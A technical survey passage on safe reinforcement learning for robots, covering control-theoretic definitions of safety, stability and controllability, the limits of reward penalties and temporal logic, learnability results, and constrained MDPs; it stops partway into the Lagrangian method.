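# Safety, stability, controllability and reachability constraints in reinforcement learning for physical systems

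## Learned robot controllers and the four properties asked of them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) credits learned control with successes that include robotic grasping and high-performance drone flight. But a robot that earns a high total reward may still collide with things occasionally, fail to recover from a shove, or be unable to reach the far side of the room. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, has exact definitions of the relevant properties, which it calls safety, stability, reachability and controllability.

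### The robot as a dynamical system

All four definitions start from the robot's state, a list of numbers that describes the robot now. Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), defined the state as the smallest set of numbers needed to predict a system's later behaviour, given its future inputs. A photograph of a moving car does not give its state, because it doesn't show the car's speed.

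*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a set of simulated test problems for safe robot control, includes three small examples. The cart-pole is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to it. Its state has four numbers, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action, or the command sent to the motors, is a single number, the horizontal force on the cart. If a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, can move only up and down, its state has two numbers, height and vertical velocity. Its action is the total thrust T, and its upward acceleration is T/m − g, where m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the drone can also move sideways and tilt, its state has six numbers and its action has two.

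The dynamics x' = f(x, u) give the next state x' from the current state x and action u. The description also includes limits on u. The vertical quadrotor's propellers only push upwards, so its thrust T cannot be negative, and the drone cannot accelerate downwards faster than in free fall. Its motors also have a maximum thrust, which limits how hard it can brake a fall. Many of the difficulties with safety and controllability come from such limits.

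A policy π is a rule that picks an action from the state, u = π(x). In current work it is usually a neural network. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives x' = f(x, π(x)), which no longer has the action as a separate input. The robot and its policy together form one system that runs by itself, which engineers call the closed loop. The same robot under a different policy is a different closed loop and may behave quite differently.

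### Learning a policy from reward

Reinforcement learning adds randomness and rewards to this model. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that earlier history makes no difference once the current state is known. The deterministic rule f is the special case in which one next state has probability one.

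The learner tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ below 1, later rewards count for less. The value function V(x) is the expected discounted total when the robot starts in x and follows the policy from there. It satisfies a recursion on which most learning algorithms depend: the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state after it.

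In the cart-pole task, for example, a traditional reward, which Yuan and colleagues include, is 1 for every step on which the pole's angle stays within a threshold. The trial ends when the pole leans further. Without discounting, the total reward is the number of steps before the fall. Suppose the controller sends 50 commands a second and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward one second ahead then has a weight of about 0.61, and one ten seconds ahead has a weight of less than 0.01. Measured from now, a policy that will drop the pole in ten seconds therefore scores almost as well as one that will never drop it.

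El Mabsout describes two broad ways of improving a policy. Policy-gradient methods run a policy that chooses actions partly at random, then adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises the expected total. Q-learning methods train a second function, often called a critic, to estimate the total that will follow a given action in a given state, and steer the policy towards actions with high estimates. Both methods work without equations describing the robot, but they need a large number of trials. The early trials go badly because the learner has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

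For that reason most training happens in simulation, where a crash does no damage. A single copy of safe-control-gym, with its graphics switched off, generates data 10 to 20 times faster than the real robot would. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator's dynamics and the world's. Yuan and colleagues let experimenters vary the masses, disturb the commands and add noise to the measurements, so that a policy does not depend on one exact set of values. Still, a property proved or observed in the simulator is a property of the simulated closed loop. The physical robot has a different f, and therefore a different closed loop, so showing that the property holds there requires a separate argument.

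### The four definitions

Write x₀ for the starting state and xₜ for the state after t steps.

**Safety.** The failure set F contains the states that the robot must never enter, such as those in which it touches a person. A policy is safe from x₀ if xₜ lies outside F for every t = 0, 1, 2, …. El Mabsout's example is an oven whose temperature must always stay below 400°F. A single violation disproves safety, however good the average behaviour, and no finite run can prove it. The test problems of Yuan and colleagues check that constraints hold at every step of a fixed-length episode, which is the most that an experiment can check. If the dynamics are random, the definition must also specify whether safety is required on every possible trajectory or only with probability one. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) states its safety property in both versions.

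**Stability.** Let x\* be an intended resting state of the closed loop, so that a robot placed exactly there stays there. The closed loop is stable at x\* if for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that, whenever x₀ is within δ of x\*, xₜ is within ε of x\* for every t. However small a deviation ε we choose to tolerate, a small enough initial disturbance never leads to a deviation larger than ε. Asymptotic stability also requires xₜ to converge to x\*, at least from nearby starts. The region of attraction is the set of all starts from which it converges. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lyapunov stability* entry defines stability for a whole motion instead of a resting point, which is the version needed for a robot that walks.

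Writers use the word "stability" loosely. El Mabsout illustrates it by convergence to a desired temperature, which covers only the return to that temperature. According to *Stability, as told by its developers*, a survey of the definitions, confusion about the fundamental concepts has built up over the years, and inexact citation has made it worse. In a robotics paper, a "stable" policy may mean that small deviations stay small, that large ones die away, or only that the robot did not fall over during the test, so it is worth checking which meaning applies.

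**Reachability.** A state y is reachable from x if a finite sequence of actions, each within the actuators' limits, can take the robot from x to y. In *Controllability Test for Nonlinear Datatic Systems*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) express this as a function g(x, y) that equals 1 if some policy drives x to y in finitely many steps and 0 otherwise. "Datatic" is their coinage for systems known only through recorded data.

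**Controllability.** A system is controllable if every state is reachable from every other. Gilbert (1963) quotes a similar definition from Kalman, in which some control action can take the system from any starting state to any desired state in finite time. Kalman's own 1960 paper has a narrower definition, in which a state is controllable if some input brings it to zero. In *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, Kalman (1968) distinguishes this from reachability, where some input leads from zero to the state, and insists that the two concepts are entirely different. For example, if a machine's state drops to zero after one step whatever the input, every state can be brought to zero, but no other state can be reached from zero. Kalman proves that the two concepts coincide for continuous-time linear systems whose equations do not change over time, so the narrower definition is enough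 for those systems. From here on, "controllable" means that every state is reachable from every other.

Safety and stability are properties of a particular policy and must hold at every future moment. If one policy lacks them, training may produce another that has them. Reachability and controllability require that a suitable sequence of actions exists. This depends on the robot and its motors, not on the policy, so training cannot change it. For example, if a drone is unable to climb with its payload, it needs bigger motors.

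A property can also combine the two kinds of quantifier. A robot can still avoid failure from its current state if there exists a policy that keeps the state outside F at every later time. The states for which such a policy exists form the viable set, which is usually smaller than the set of all states outside F.

Being able to reach a state is also different from actually reaching it. Perkins and Barto list properties of a learning agent's actual behaviour with respect to a target set T, and small changes in the quantifiers give different guarantees. The agent may reach T at some time, reach T and remain there from some time on, or spend infinitely many steps in T without ever settling there. They mention a robot arm that moves to a goal position. The optimisation problem ends when the arm arrives, but its owner may still care whether it stays there. Controllability doesn't guarantee that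 a system can stay in a state it reaches, either. A car can be at a given spot at 60 km/h, but it cannot remain in that state.

### Cases that pull the properties apart

In general, none of these four properties implies another, although people often treat them as aspects of one good behaviour. They do sometimes go together. El Mabsout gives the example of a Segway-like robot, where an unstable controller is unsafe because the robot topples and may hurt the rider.

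A stable controller can still be unsafe. Suppose an arm with one joint rests at 0 degrees, and its policy moves it back towards rest at a speed proportional to its angle. If it starts at 90 degrees, its angle after time t is 90e^(−kt), for some positive constant k. This closed loop is stable, and the arm returns to rest from any starting angle without overshoot. But if a person is standing at 45 degrees, the arm hits them at time (ln 2)/k. A proof of stability would still be correct, because the definition of stability doesn't mention the failure set. A larger k makes the policy more strongly stabilising, but it also makes the arm hit the person sooner and harder.

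In the opposite case, a drone never crashes but never settles. Suppose the vertical quadrotor tries to hover at 5 metres in a room 10 metres high, and its policy sets the thrust so that the upward acceleration is −e + 0.1(1 − e²)v, where e is its height above the 5-metre mark and v is its vertical velocity. The first term pulls the drone back towards the mark. The second pushes it in its direction of motion when it is within a metre of the mark, and slows it when it is further away. This is the van der Pol oscillator, a standard example in the theory of vibrations. A disturbance of a centimetre grows until the drone is bobbing between roughly 3 and 7 metres, so from such a start it never hits the floor or ceiling. Yet the hover point is unstable, because even the smallest disturbance eventually carries the drone more than half a metre away from it.

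A system that is controllable with unlimited motor torque may not be controllable with a real motor. Perkins and Barto study a pendulum with unit mass and length, whose angular acceleration is sin θ + u, where θ is the angle from upright and u is the motor's torque. Near upright, sin θ is close to θ, so the sum of the angle and the angular velocity, z, changes at the rate z + u. With unlimited torque, a controller can always choose u to counteract z and bring the pole upright. If the motor can deliver at most 0.5 in either direction, then once z exceeds 0.5 it keeps growing whatever torque is applied. A pole at rest 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) from upright will therefore fall even if the motor applies its full torque against the fall.

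The quantity z is an unstable mode, a direction in which deviations grow by themselves. Kalman's paper contains the general result for linear systems that would be controllable with unlimited input. When the input is bounded, the states that can still be brought to zero form a bounded region along the unstable directions but are unrestricted in all other directions. A weak motor can therefore still correct deviations of any size in those other directions, but it takes longer.

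Even with the weak motor, a real pendulum can return to upright by a route that the approximation near upright leaves out. It can fall, swing through the bottom, and gain a little energy on each pass until it comes up again on the other side. Perkins and Barto's learning agents face a swing-up task of this type. A legged robot leaning at the same angle can't take this route because it would hit the floor. Whether a state is reachable can thus depend on which states count as failures along the way.

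### A cart rolling towards a wall

A simple example illustrates all four properties, and we will use it for calculations later. A cart rolls along a straight, level track with a wall at its end. Its state consists of its distance to the wall and its speed towards the wall. Its action is a forward or backward force, up to a fixed maximum. The cart fails if it touches the wall.

A cart one centimetre from the wall and moving fast is outside the failure set, but it will hit the wall because it needs more room to brake than it has. A safety check therefore has to compare the cart's distance from the wall with its speed, rather than only check for contact.

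Without the wall, the cart is controllable however weak its motor is. It has no mode that grows by itself, so by Kalman's result a limit on force only makes the cart take longer to reach a given state. With the wall, there are some states from which the cart will crash whatever the motor does. A policy that parks the cart at a mark ten centimetres from the wall can be asymptotically stable and still cause a crash, if the cart overshoots the mark by twenty centimetres before settling. A policy that moves the cart back and forth in the middle of the track forever is safe, even though the cart never settles.

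A policy that never moves a cart at rest is safe, but the robot has work to do, so the policy also needs a reward for doing it. In *Underactuated Robotics*, his MIT course notes, Tedrake (2024) complains that many robots "move far too conservatively" and achieve a fraction of what their mechanics allow. Learning is an attractive way to get the rest of that performance, but doing so pushes a robot closer to the limit of what its motors can correct.

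### From control theory to learning

The definition of stability goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov, who posed the general problem of the stability of motion in an 1892 memoir. He also introduced the energy-like functions, now called Lyapunov functions, that engineers still use to prove stability.

Controllability is a newer concept. In his 1968 lectures, Kalman traces it to 1950s engineering work on bringing a system to its target in the shortest possible time. He formulated the definition in early 1959. Two years earlier, he had tried to show that controllability almost always holds instead of stating it as an assumption, which he later called a serious conceptual error. A similar error persists in machine learning, where Yang and colleagues observe that most methods that learn from data, including reinforcement learning, assume without checking that all states are controllable.

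Perkins and Barto's paper was an early attempt to build such guarantees into reinforcement learning. They objected that most algorithms gave no guarantees about the quality of control during learning. Early policies are often poor, and performance does not improve steadily with many algorithms. Learning also requires exploration, which can make a good policy perform worse. Stopping learning removes these dangers, but it can still be difficult or even impossible to determine whether the final policy is safe and successful in every situation.

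Perkins and Barto noticed that control engineers often avoid this trouble by aiming for a qualitative goal, such as keeping a state within a range, which they can prove they have met. They therefore restricted the learner to switching among controllers that a person has designed with a Lyapunov function so that any order of switching is acceptable. The guarantee holds even if the learner chooses at random, explores or makes mistakes, because the proof does not depend on how the learner chooses. They acknowledge that a suitable Lyapunov function may be hard to find, and that the restriction may exclude better behaviour that would also have been acceptable.

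Current research likewise uses reward for performance and something else for the guarantee. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents safe reinforcement learning as reward maximisation with added hard constraints, cost budgets and safety requirements. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the more rigorous methods from control theory concentrate on meeting the specification, or on maximising the probability of meeting it, and neglect costs such as energy or time.

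Each of the four properties raises two questions. The first is whether we can write it down in a form that a learning algorithm can use and that captures what people wanted from the robot. This is easy for the cart, since everyone agrees on where the wall is, but for a robot in a kitchen, someone has to decide which states count as failures. The second is whether we can make a learned controller have the property. Training produces a network that did well in its training trials, whereas safety and stability must hold at every later moment, including in situations that never occurred in those trials.

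## What reward functions and temporal logic can and cannot express

The usual way to include safety in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a bad state. The learning algorithm stays the same, and the designer has to choose only the size of the penalty, but this is hard to do.

### How large a penalty has to be

Part of the trouble is discounting, which made a fall ten seconds away hardly matter in the cart-pole example. With γ at 0.99, a failure that far ahead (500 steps) counts for about 0.7% of its penalty. A penalty of 100 points equals the upper limit, 1/(1 − γ), on the discounted total of a robot that earns at most 1 point per step. But ten seconds before the crash, that penalty is worth less than 1 point, so a single extra point now would make up for it.

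*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) offsets the discount factor γ by setting the penalty for failure to r_max / ((1 − γ)γ^T), where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step and T is the length of an episode. Even after discounting, the penalty for a failure at any time is then at least as large as the total reward the robot could collect. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 15,000 for an episode of 500 steps and about 2.3 million for one of 1,000 steps. This guarantee only covers failures that are certain. If a shortcut has a 1% chance of ending in a crash, the expected penalty is a hundred times smaller. A huge penalty can also spoil learning, because early in training almost any movement may lead to a failure, so standing still looks best.

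Penalties of this size can work. Zeitler and colleagues simulated aircraft that had to follow a leader at a safe distance and reach a target region, while earning reward for using an experimental controller. They trained policies with proximal policy optimisation, a common policy-gradient method, and kept the one with the highest success rate. In all three scenarios, that policy met the requirements in every test episode. But their formula requires a known episode length.

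Zeitler and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that also supports using penalties. If some policy in an environment stays safe with probability one, then there is a reward function whose best policy is safe and earns as much as any safe policy can. The theorem does not extend to goals, because there may be no best policy. Suppose a drone earns a point for every second of filming and must eventually land. It can always earn a little more by landing one second later, but if it never lands, it breaks the requirement. A policy can only come arbitrarily close to the maximum, for example by filming for a long fixed time and then landing.

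The reward function in that theorem may depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which a learner doesn't know. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no single discounted reward works for reachability or safety under all transition probabilities. Suppose a robot gets one point when it reaches its charging dock. A short route gets it there in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. A slow route has a 1% chance of getting it there at each step, so the robot is certain to arrive eventually. With γ at 0.99, the short route is worth about 0.89 points and the slow one about 0.50, so the learner prefers the short route even though it is less reliable. Raising γ fixes this case, but an even slower route would bring the problem back.

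Jothimurugan shows that averaging the reward over an endless run, instead of discounting it, solves the problem for reachability and safety. A robot that gets a point for every step after its arrival averages 1 point per step in the long run on the slow route and 0.9 on the short one. However, most learning algorithms with guarantees are for discounted rewards.

### Why one reward cannot hold a threshold

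Reward functions have limits beyond those caused by discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study which tasks a single reward function can express. They define a task as a ranking of all policies from worst to best. A reward function expresses the task if the expected discounted total reward J(π) ranks the policies in the same order. The reward must be Markovian, meaning it may depend only on the current state and action.

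Suppose a designer cares about several things, such as parcels delivered and distance kept from people. Each has its own reward function, R₁ to Rₖ, with expected totals J₁ to Jₖ, and some rule turns these totals into a ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward function gives the same ranking, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ also gives it.

The proof describes each policy by a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action. Each number is how often the policy uses that pair, with later uses discounted. J is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its pair, so it is a linear function of the list, as are J₁ to Jₖ. Because the ranking depends only on J₁ to Jₖ, two policies that agree on all of them must tie and so have the same J. The lists that policies can produce fill a solid region of the flat space in which they lie, so any two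 points in that space that agree on J₁ to Jₖ also have the same J. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ.

A weighted sum of A and B cannot express the instruction "maximise A, subject to B reaching a threshold". Among policies that meet the threshold, extra B has no value, so the weight on B would have to be zero. Among policies that miss it, Skalse and Abate rank by B alone, so the weight on A would have to be zero too. The exceptions are degenerate cases in which A and B rank all policies identically, every policy meets the threshold, or no policy gets above it.

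This explains much of the difficulty with penalties. A weighted sum always sets an exchange rate between reward and safety, so enough extra deliveries can offset a little more danger. The designer wanted the agent to meet a safety threshold regardless of how many deliveries it gave up, and to take no extra caution once it had met it. Constrained MDPs avoid the exchange rate by keeping the cost separate from the reward.

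Skalse and Abate prove a related result about risk. We might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second has the higher average. Economists model such caution by applying a curved function to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. For discount factors of at least 0.5, a second reward function cannot reproduce such a curve over all possible trajectories. It can only rescale the total or add a constant. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the robot has already earned, which a Markovian reward does not record.

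### Tasks about what the robot could do

Some instructions require a robot to remain able to do something, whether or not it ever does it. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". They call such tasks modal, and formalise them with a reward that depends on the state, the action and the environment's whole transition function.

In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express a modal task, because the designer can work out which states have a way back and penalise the others. But no ordinary reward expresses the task in all environments unless the task is "vacuous". This is nearly true by definition, since a vacuous task is one for which a single ordinary reward gives the correct ranking in every environment, but useful tasks are not vacuous. Suppose two warehouses have the same rooms and the same robot, but the storeroom door opens from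 both sides in the first and locks behind the robot in the second. Going in is harmless in the first warehouse and breaks the instruction to keep a way back in the second, but an ordinary reward gives it the same value in both.

Viability and controllability are modal in this sense because their definitions require that a suitable policy or sequence of actions exists. A designer must therefore analyse the robot's dynamics before writing "stay controllable" as a reward.

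One good objection to these results is that a roboticist usually has one robot and a simulator of it, so a reward for one known environment may be enough. Skalse and Abate answer that listing all the states from which return is possible is laborious and defeats the purpose of learning in an unknown environment. I find this only partly convincing for robotics, where engineers do compute such sets for small systems. A stronger reply is the sim-to-real gap, since a reward built from the simulator's dynamics can be wrong for the real robot.

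The second objection is that nobody needs a ranking of all policies. To make only one chosen policy optimal, it is enough to give a reward of 1 for each action that policy would take and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate agree that this works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They reply that training on a real robotics problem rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find. That is true, but the ranking doesn't have to be perfect. A reward that placed every safe policy above every unsafe one would satisfy most people, even if it misordered the policies within each group.

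### Temporal logic

Another approach is to state the requirement in a formal language. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking computer programs, describes sequences of states. Its basic statements, such as "up" or "goal", are true or false in each state. Formulas combine these statements using "and", "or", "not" and the operators G (always, from now on), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). The aim is then to find a policy that maximizes the probability that the formula is true. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of learning, uses the same objective.

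*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) translates three standard control problems into LTL. Keeping the cart-pole's pole upright is "G up". Driving an underpowered car to the top of a hill is "F goal". Swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is "F G up", meaning that eventually the pendulum is always up. The order of the operators matters because "G F up" only requires the pendulum to keep returning to upright, so a pendulum that keeps spinning satisfies it. Perkins and Barto's three guarantees about a target set T become F T (reach it), F G T (reach it and stay) and G F T (keep coming back).

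Formulas can also combine requirements. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices repeatedly, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. All three requirements fit in one line of LTL, and nobody has to decide how to weigh office visits against interrupted meetings.

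An LTL formula is either true or false for a given run, so a drone that clears the floor by a millimetre does as well as one that clears it by a metre. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and time limits, as in "for the next ten seconds, height is at least 1 metre". It also has a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The size of the score shows by how much. For "height is at least 1 metre", the score is the height minus 1. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, "eventually" takes the highest, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign.

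Suppose a drone's height at three successive moments is 3, 1.4 and 2 metres. "Always at least 1 metre" scores 0.4, because the lowest height is 0.4 metres above the limit. "Eventually at least 2.5 metres" scores 0.5, because the highest height is 0.5 metres above the target. Joining the two conditions with "and" gives the smaller score, 0.4. These scores give a learner more information than a true-or-false verdict. But if one condition is in metres and the other in metres per second, "and" compares numbers in different units. The designer must then choose a scale, which brings back some of the problems with weights.

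Neither logic can express modal tasks. As Skalse and Abate point out, LTL describes only what actually happens. If the warehouse robot enters the storeroom and works there forever, its sequence of states is the same whether or not the door has locked, so no LTL formula can distinguish the two cases. Branching-time logics, such as computation tree logic (CTL), can express many statements about what is possible, because they describe all the possible futures from each state. In CTL, "always able to return to the start" is written AG EF start, which means that on every path, at every moment, some continuation leads back to the start.

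Stability requires small disturbances to have small effects. The formula "F G up" does not express this requirement, because it holds even if the pendulum swings arbitrarily far before it settles.

### Why a finite number of trials may not be enough

Even if an LTL formula captures a requirement exactly, there may be no guarantee that a learner can satisfy it. In the standard guarantee, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), the user picks two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials must grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

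Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that no algorithm can give this guarantee for "F h", eventually reach h. They use two environments that differ only in which action leads to h. In both, the robot starts in a state g, from which it can move to a good state h or a bad state q, and it can never leave either. In the first environment, action 1 moves the robot from g to h with a small probability p, and action 2 moves it from g to q with the same probability. Otherwise, the robot stays in g. The second environment swaps the two actions. In either environment, always taking the action that leads to h reaches it with probability one, and always taking the other action never reaches it.

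Until the robot has left g at least once, its observations fit both environments equally well, so the learner can only guess. The chance of leaving g within N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million and N is 1,000, that is about 0.1%. At 50 commands a second, 1,000 tries take 20 seconds, while an exit from g occurs on average once in five and a half hours. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) tries. For δ = 0.1 this is 1.6 million tries, and if p is one in a billion it is 1.6 billion. Since the learner doesn't know p, no number of tries fixed in advance is enough.

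The same two environments show that the safety requirement "G not q" has no PAC algorithm either. Yang, Littman and Carbin extend the argument to any formula that cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps. For each such formula, there is an infinite run that satisfies it but could, from any step, continue differently and violate it, or one that violates it but could continue differently and satisfy it. They use this run to label the states of a similar pair of environments so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching h. They conclude that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if it can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. The proof also covers learning with a simulator that can start from any state, so having one doesn't help.

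This result does not apply to discounted rewards, because discounting makes rare events unimportant. With γ at 0.99 and p at one in a million, a reward of one point for reaching h has an expected discounted value of about 0.0001 points at the start. Both actions are then nearly optimal, so the learner meets its guarantee without finding out which one is right. This is a problem for safety, where rare events are often the ones that matter.

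Jothimurugan proves separately that safety has no PAC algorithm, and traces this to a lack of robustness. A robot that stays safe at each step with probability one is safe forever with probability one, but if the probability per step is 0.999999, the robot is certain to fail eventually. Tests of any fixed length may fail to distinguish these two cases.

Yang, Littman and Carbin also tested existing algorithms on the look-alike environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. Each algorithm eventually learned the right action, but the number of samples it needed to succeed 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell. This matches the theory, but the environments were built to be difficult. Jothimurugan notes that such algorithms often do well in practice and suggests that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible.

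### Three ways round the result

The simplest approach is to set a time limit. 500 steps are always enough to determine whether "up for the next 500 steps" holds, so PAC algorithms exist for this formula. A time limit may be all that's needed for robots that run on a battery or work a shift. At 50 commands a second, a failure probability of one in a million per step gives an 84% chance of getting through an hour, which is a figure an engineer can use. But the time limit has to be realistic, because the guarantee doesn't cover what happens after it.

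Another way is to tell the learner more about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) adds a number T, called the ε-recurrence time. Under any fixed policy, a robot in a finite environment eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and visits all of them again and again. T is long enough that, whichever policy the robot follows, it will have visited every state in such a group twice with probability at least 1 − ε. The first T steps of a run are therefore probably enough to reveal its long-term behaviour.

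Their algorithm builds a model of the environment from its trials. It treats any action tried fewer than k times in a state as certain to succeed, which draws the robot towards what it has not yet explored. It then computes the best policy for this optimistic model, runs the policy for T steps, updates the model and repeats. It stops when the current policy can no longer reach a state and take an action there that has been tried fewer than k times, all within T steps. The number of samples is polynomial in the inputs if T is counted as one of them.

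A polynomial number of tries can still be large. Perez and colleagues' gridworld example has 12 states, 4 actions and T = 19. With their settings (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1), the formula for k gives about 71 million tries for each state-action pair. Their program took about 40 minutes in simulation, but a physical robot at 50 commands a second would need more than two weeks for a single pair. Perez and colleagues suspect that k is larger than necessary, since every run they observed produced an optimal policy.

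The designer must also choose T. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound for T based on the smallest transition probability, but it can be very loose. For 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, the bound is about 20 billion steps. Someone who understands the machine may be able to choose a smaller value, but the guarantee then depends on that choice being right.

The remaining option is to change what the formula means. Some researchers discount temporal logic, so that events far in the future count for less, as they do with rewards. Others use a reward with an adjustable parameter, such as a discount factor. Once the parameter is close enough to 1, the best policy for that reward is also best for the original formula. According to Jothimurugan, how close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In practice, people choose a value near 1 and hope it is close enough.

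### Learning from automata

Whether a robot has completed "visit A, then B, and never touch C" depends on its history, while ordinary rewards and policies depend only on the current state. Most learners for temporal logic therefore translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of progress. For this task it has four states: waiting for A, waiting for B, finished and failed. Adding the automaton's state to the robot's own makes a reward of 1 for finishing Markovian. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, because they keep the set of states fixed.

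In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues trace this approach to work by Sadigh and others in 2014. The approach's main weakness is that the learner gets no reward until it finishes the whole task, which an untrained robot may never do. Researchers have usually handled safety by ending the trial after a violation or subtracting a penalty from the reward.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, or ACQL (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025), is designed to fix both problems. It finds the automaton states from which success is no longer possible and turns the transitions that lead to them into safety conditions for each stage of the task. The other transitions give the current subgoals. To learn from failed attempts, ACQL relabels them as if the place where the robot ended up had been its goal.

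ACQL then trains two critics, one to estimate future reward and the other to estimate the lowest robustness score the safety conditions will have at any later step. The policy takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose safety estimate is above zero. Because the safety critic uses the minimum instead of a sum, good behaviour later cannot make up for a violation, and there is no penalty weight to tune.

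Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi compared ACQL with two earlier methods on three simulated robots. The logical options method trains a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 points for every unsafe step. The reward machine method ends the trial at the first violation. The table gives the percentage of test runs that satisfied the whole formula, averaged over five training runs.

| Robot | Task | ACQL | Logical options | Reward machine |
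|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Two goals in order | 83.8 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Point mass | One goal, avoiding a region | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Quadcopter | Two goals in order | 100.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Quadcopter | One goal, avoiding a region | 95.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| Four-legged robot | Two goals in order | 98.8 | 91.2 | 1.2 |
| Four-legged robot | One goal, avoiding a region | 85.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

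The method with the penalty does well on tasks with nothing to avoid but mostly fails on the others, even at 1,000 points per step. Penalties can work, since Zeitler and colleagues had much better results with them, though on different tasks and with the penalty's size matched to the length of the episode. The safety critic's use of a minimum also seems to matter a great deal. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced it with the usual discounted sum of costs, average success on the tasks with safety conditions fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

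They also trained a policy to move a robot arm past three subgoals inside a storage cabinet without touching the walls or table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on a real arm. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, so this was an easy test of sim-to-real transfer.

An 85% success rate is still far from enforcing a constraint. Manganaris and colleagues prove that ACQL converges to the best policy as training continues indefinitely, but only for finite numbers of states and actions, so the proof doesn't cover the networks they trained. ACQL also accepts only formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can represent, which excludes the pendulum task, "F G up".

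In the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the number of basic statements in the formula. No finite automaton can check a task that involves unlimited counting, such as doing B exactly as many times as A. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) replaces the automaton with a network, the predictor, trained to estimate from the history so far whether the robot will go on to satisfy the specification. The policy receives the predictor's internal features in place of the automaton's state. In experiments that included navigation by a simulated four-legged robot, this method outperformed methods that use an automaton, and it also handled a counting task.

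Brozovich and colleagues prove that these features can replace the automaton's state if the predictor's error is at most ε and any two stages of the task differ by more than 4ε in their chance of eventual success. The second condition is hard to meet early in training, when the robot almost never completes the task. The chance of success is then close to zero at every stage, so the predictor has little basis for distinguishing the stages.

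## Safety as a budget on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the penalty in the reward with a separate cost that has its own limit. *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed making this the standard formalism for robots that must stay safe while they learn. OpenAI released the paper's test problems as *Safety Gym* in 2019.

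### Counting cost separately

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) is an MDP in which each step produces a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 whenever the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. If J(π) is the expected discounted total reward of a policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected discounted total cost, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where the number d is the budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, allow several costs, each with its own budget.

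Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 points and costs 30 in scrapes against the shelves, or a slow route, which earns 6 points and costs 10. With a budget of 20 on expected cost, the best policy picks each route with probability 1/2. On average, it earns 8 points and costs 20. Half of its journeys still cost 30, because the budget applies only to the average.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and there are finitely many states and actions, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. Robots have continuous states and partly unknown dynamics, so they need methods that learn from trials. Researchers mostly test these methods in simulation, on Safety Gym or the newer *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A simulated robot may have to drive to a goal past hazards, press buttons, push a box, or run without exceeding a speed limit.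 Unsafe steps add to its cost.

### A price that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. It introduces a number λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, and combines reward and cost into

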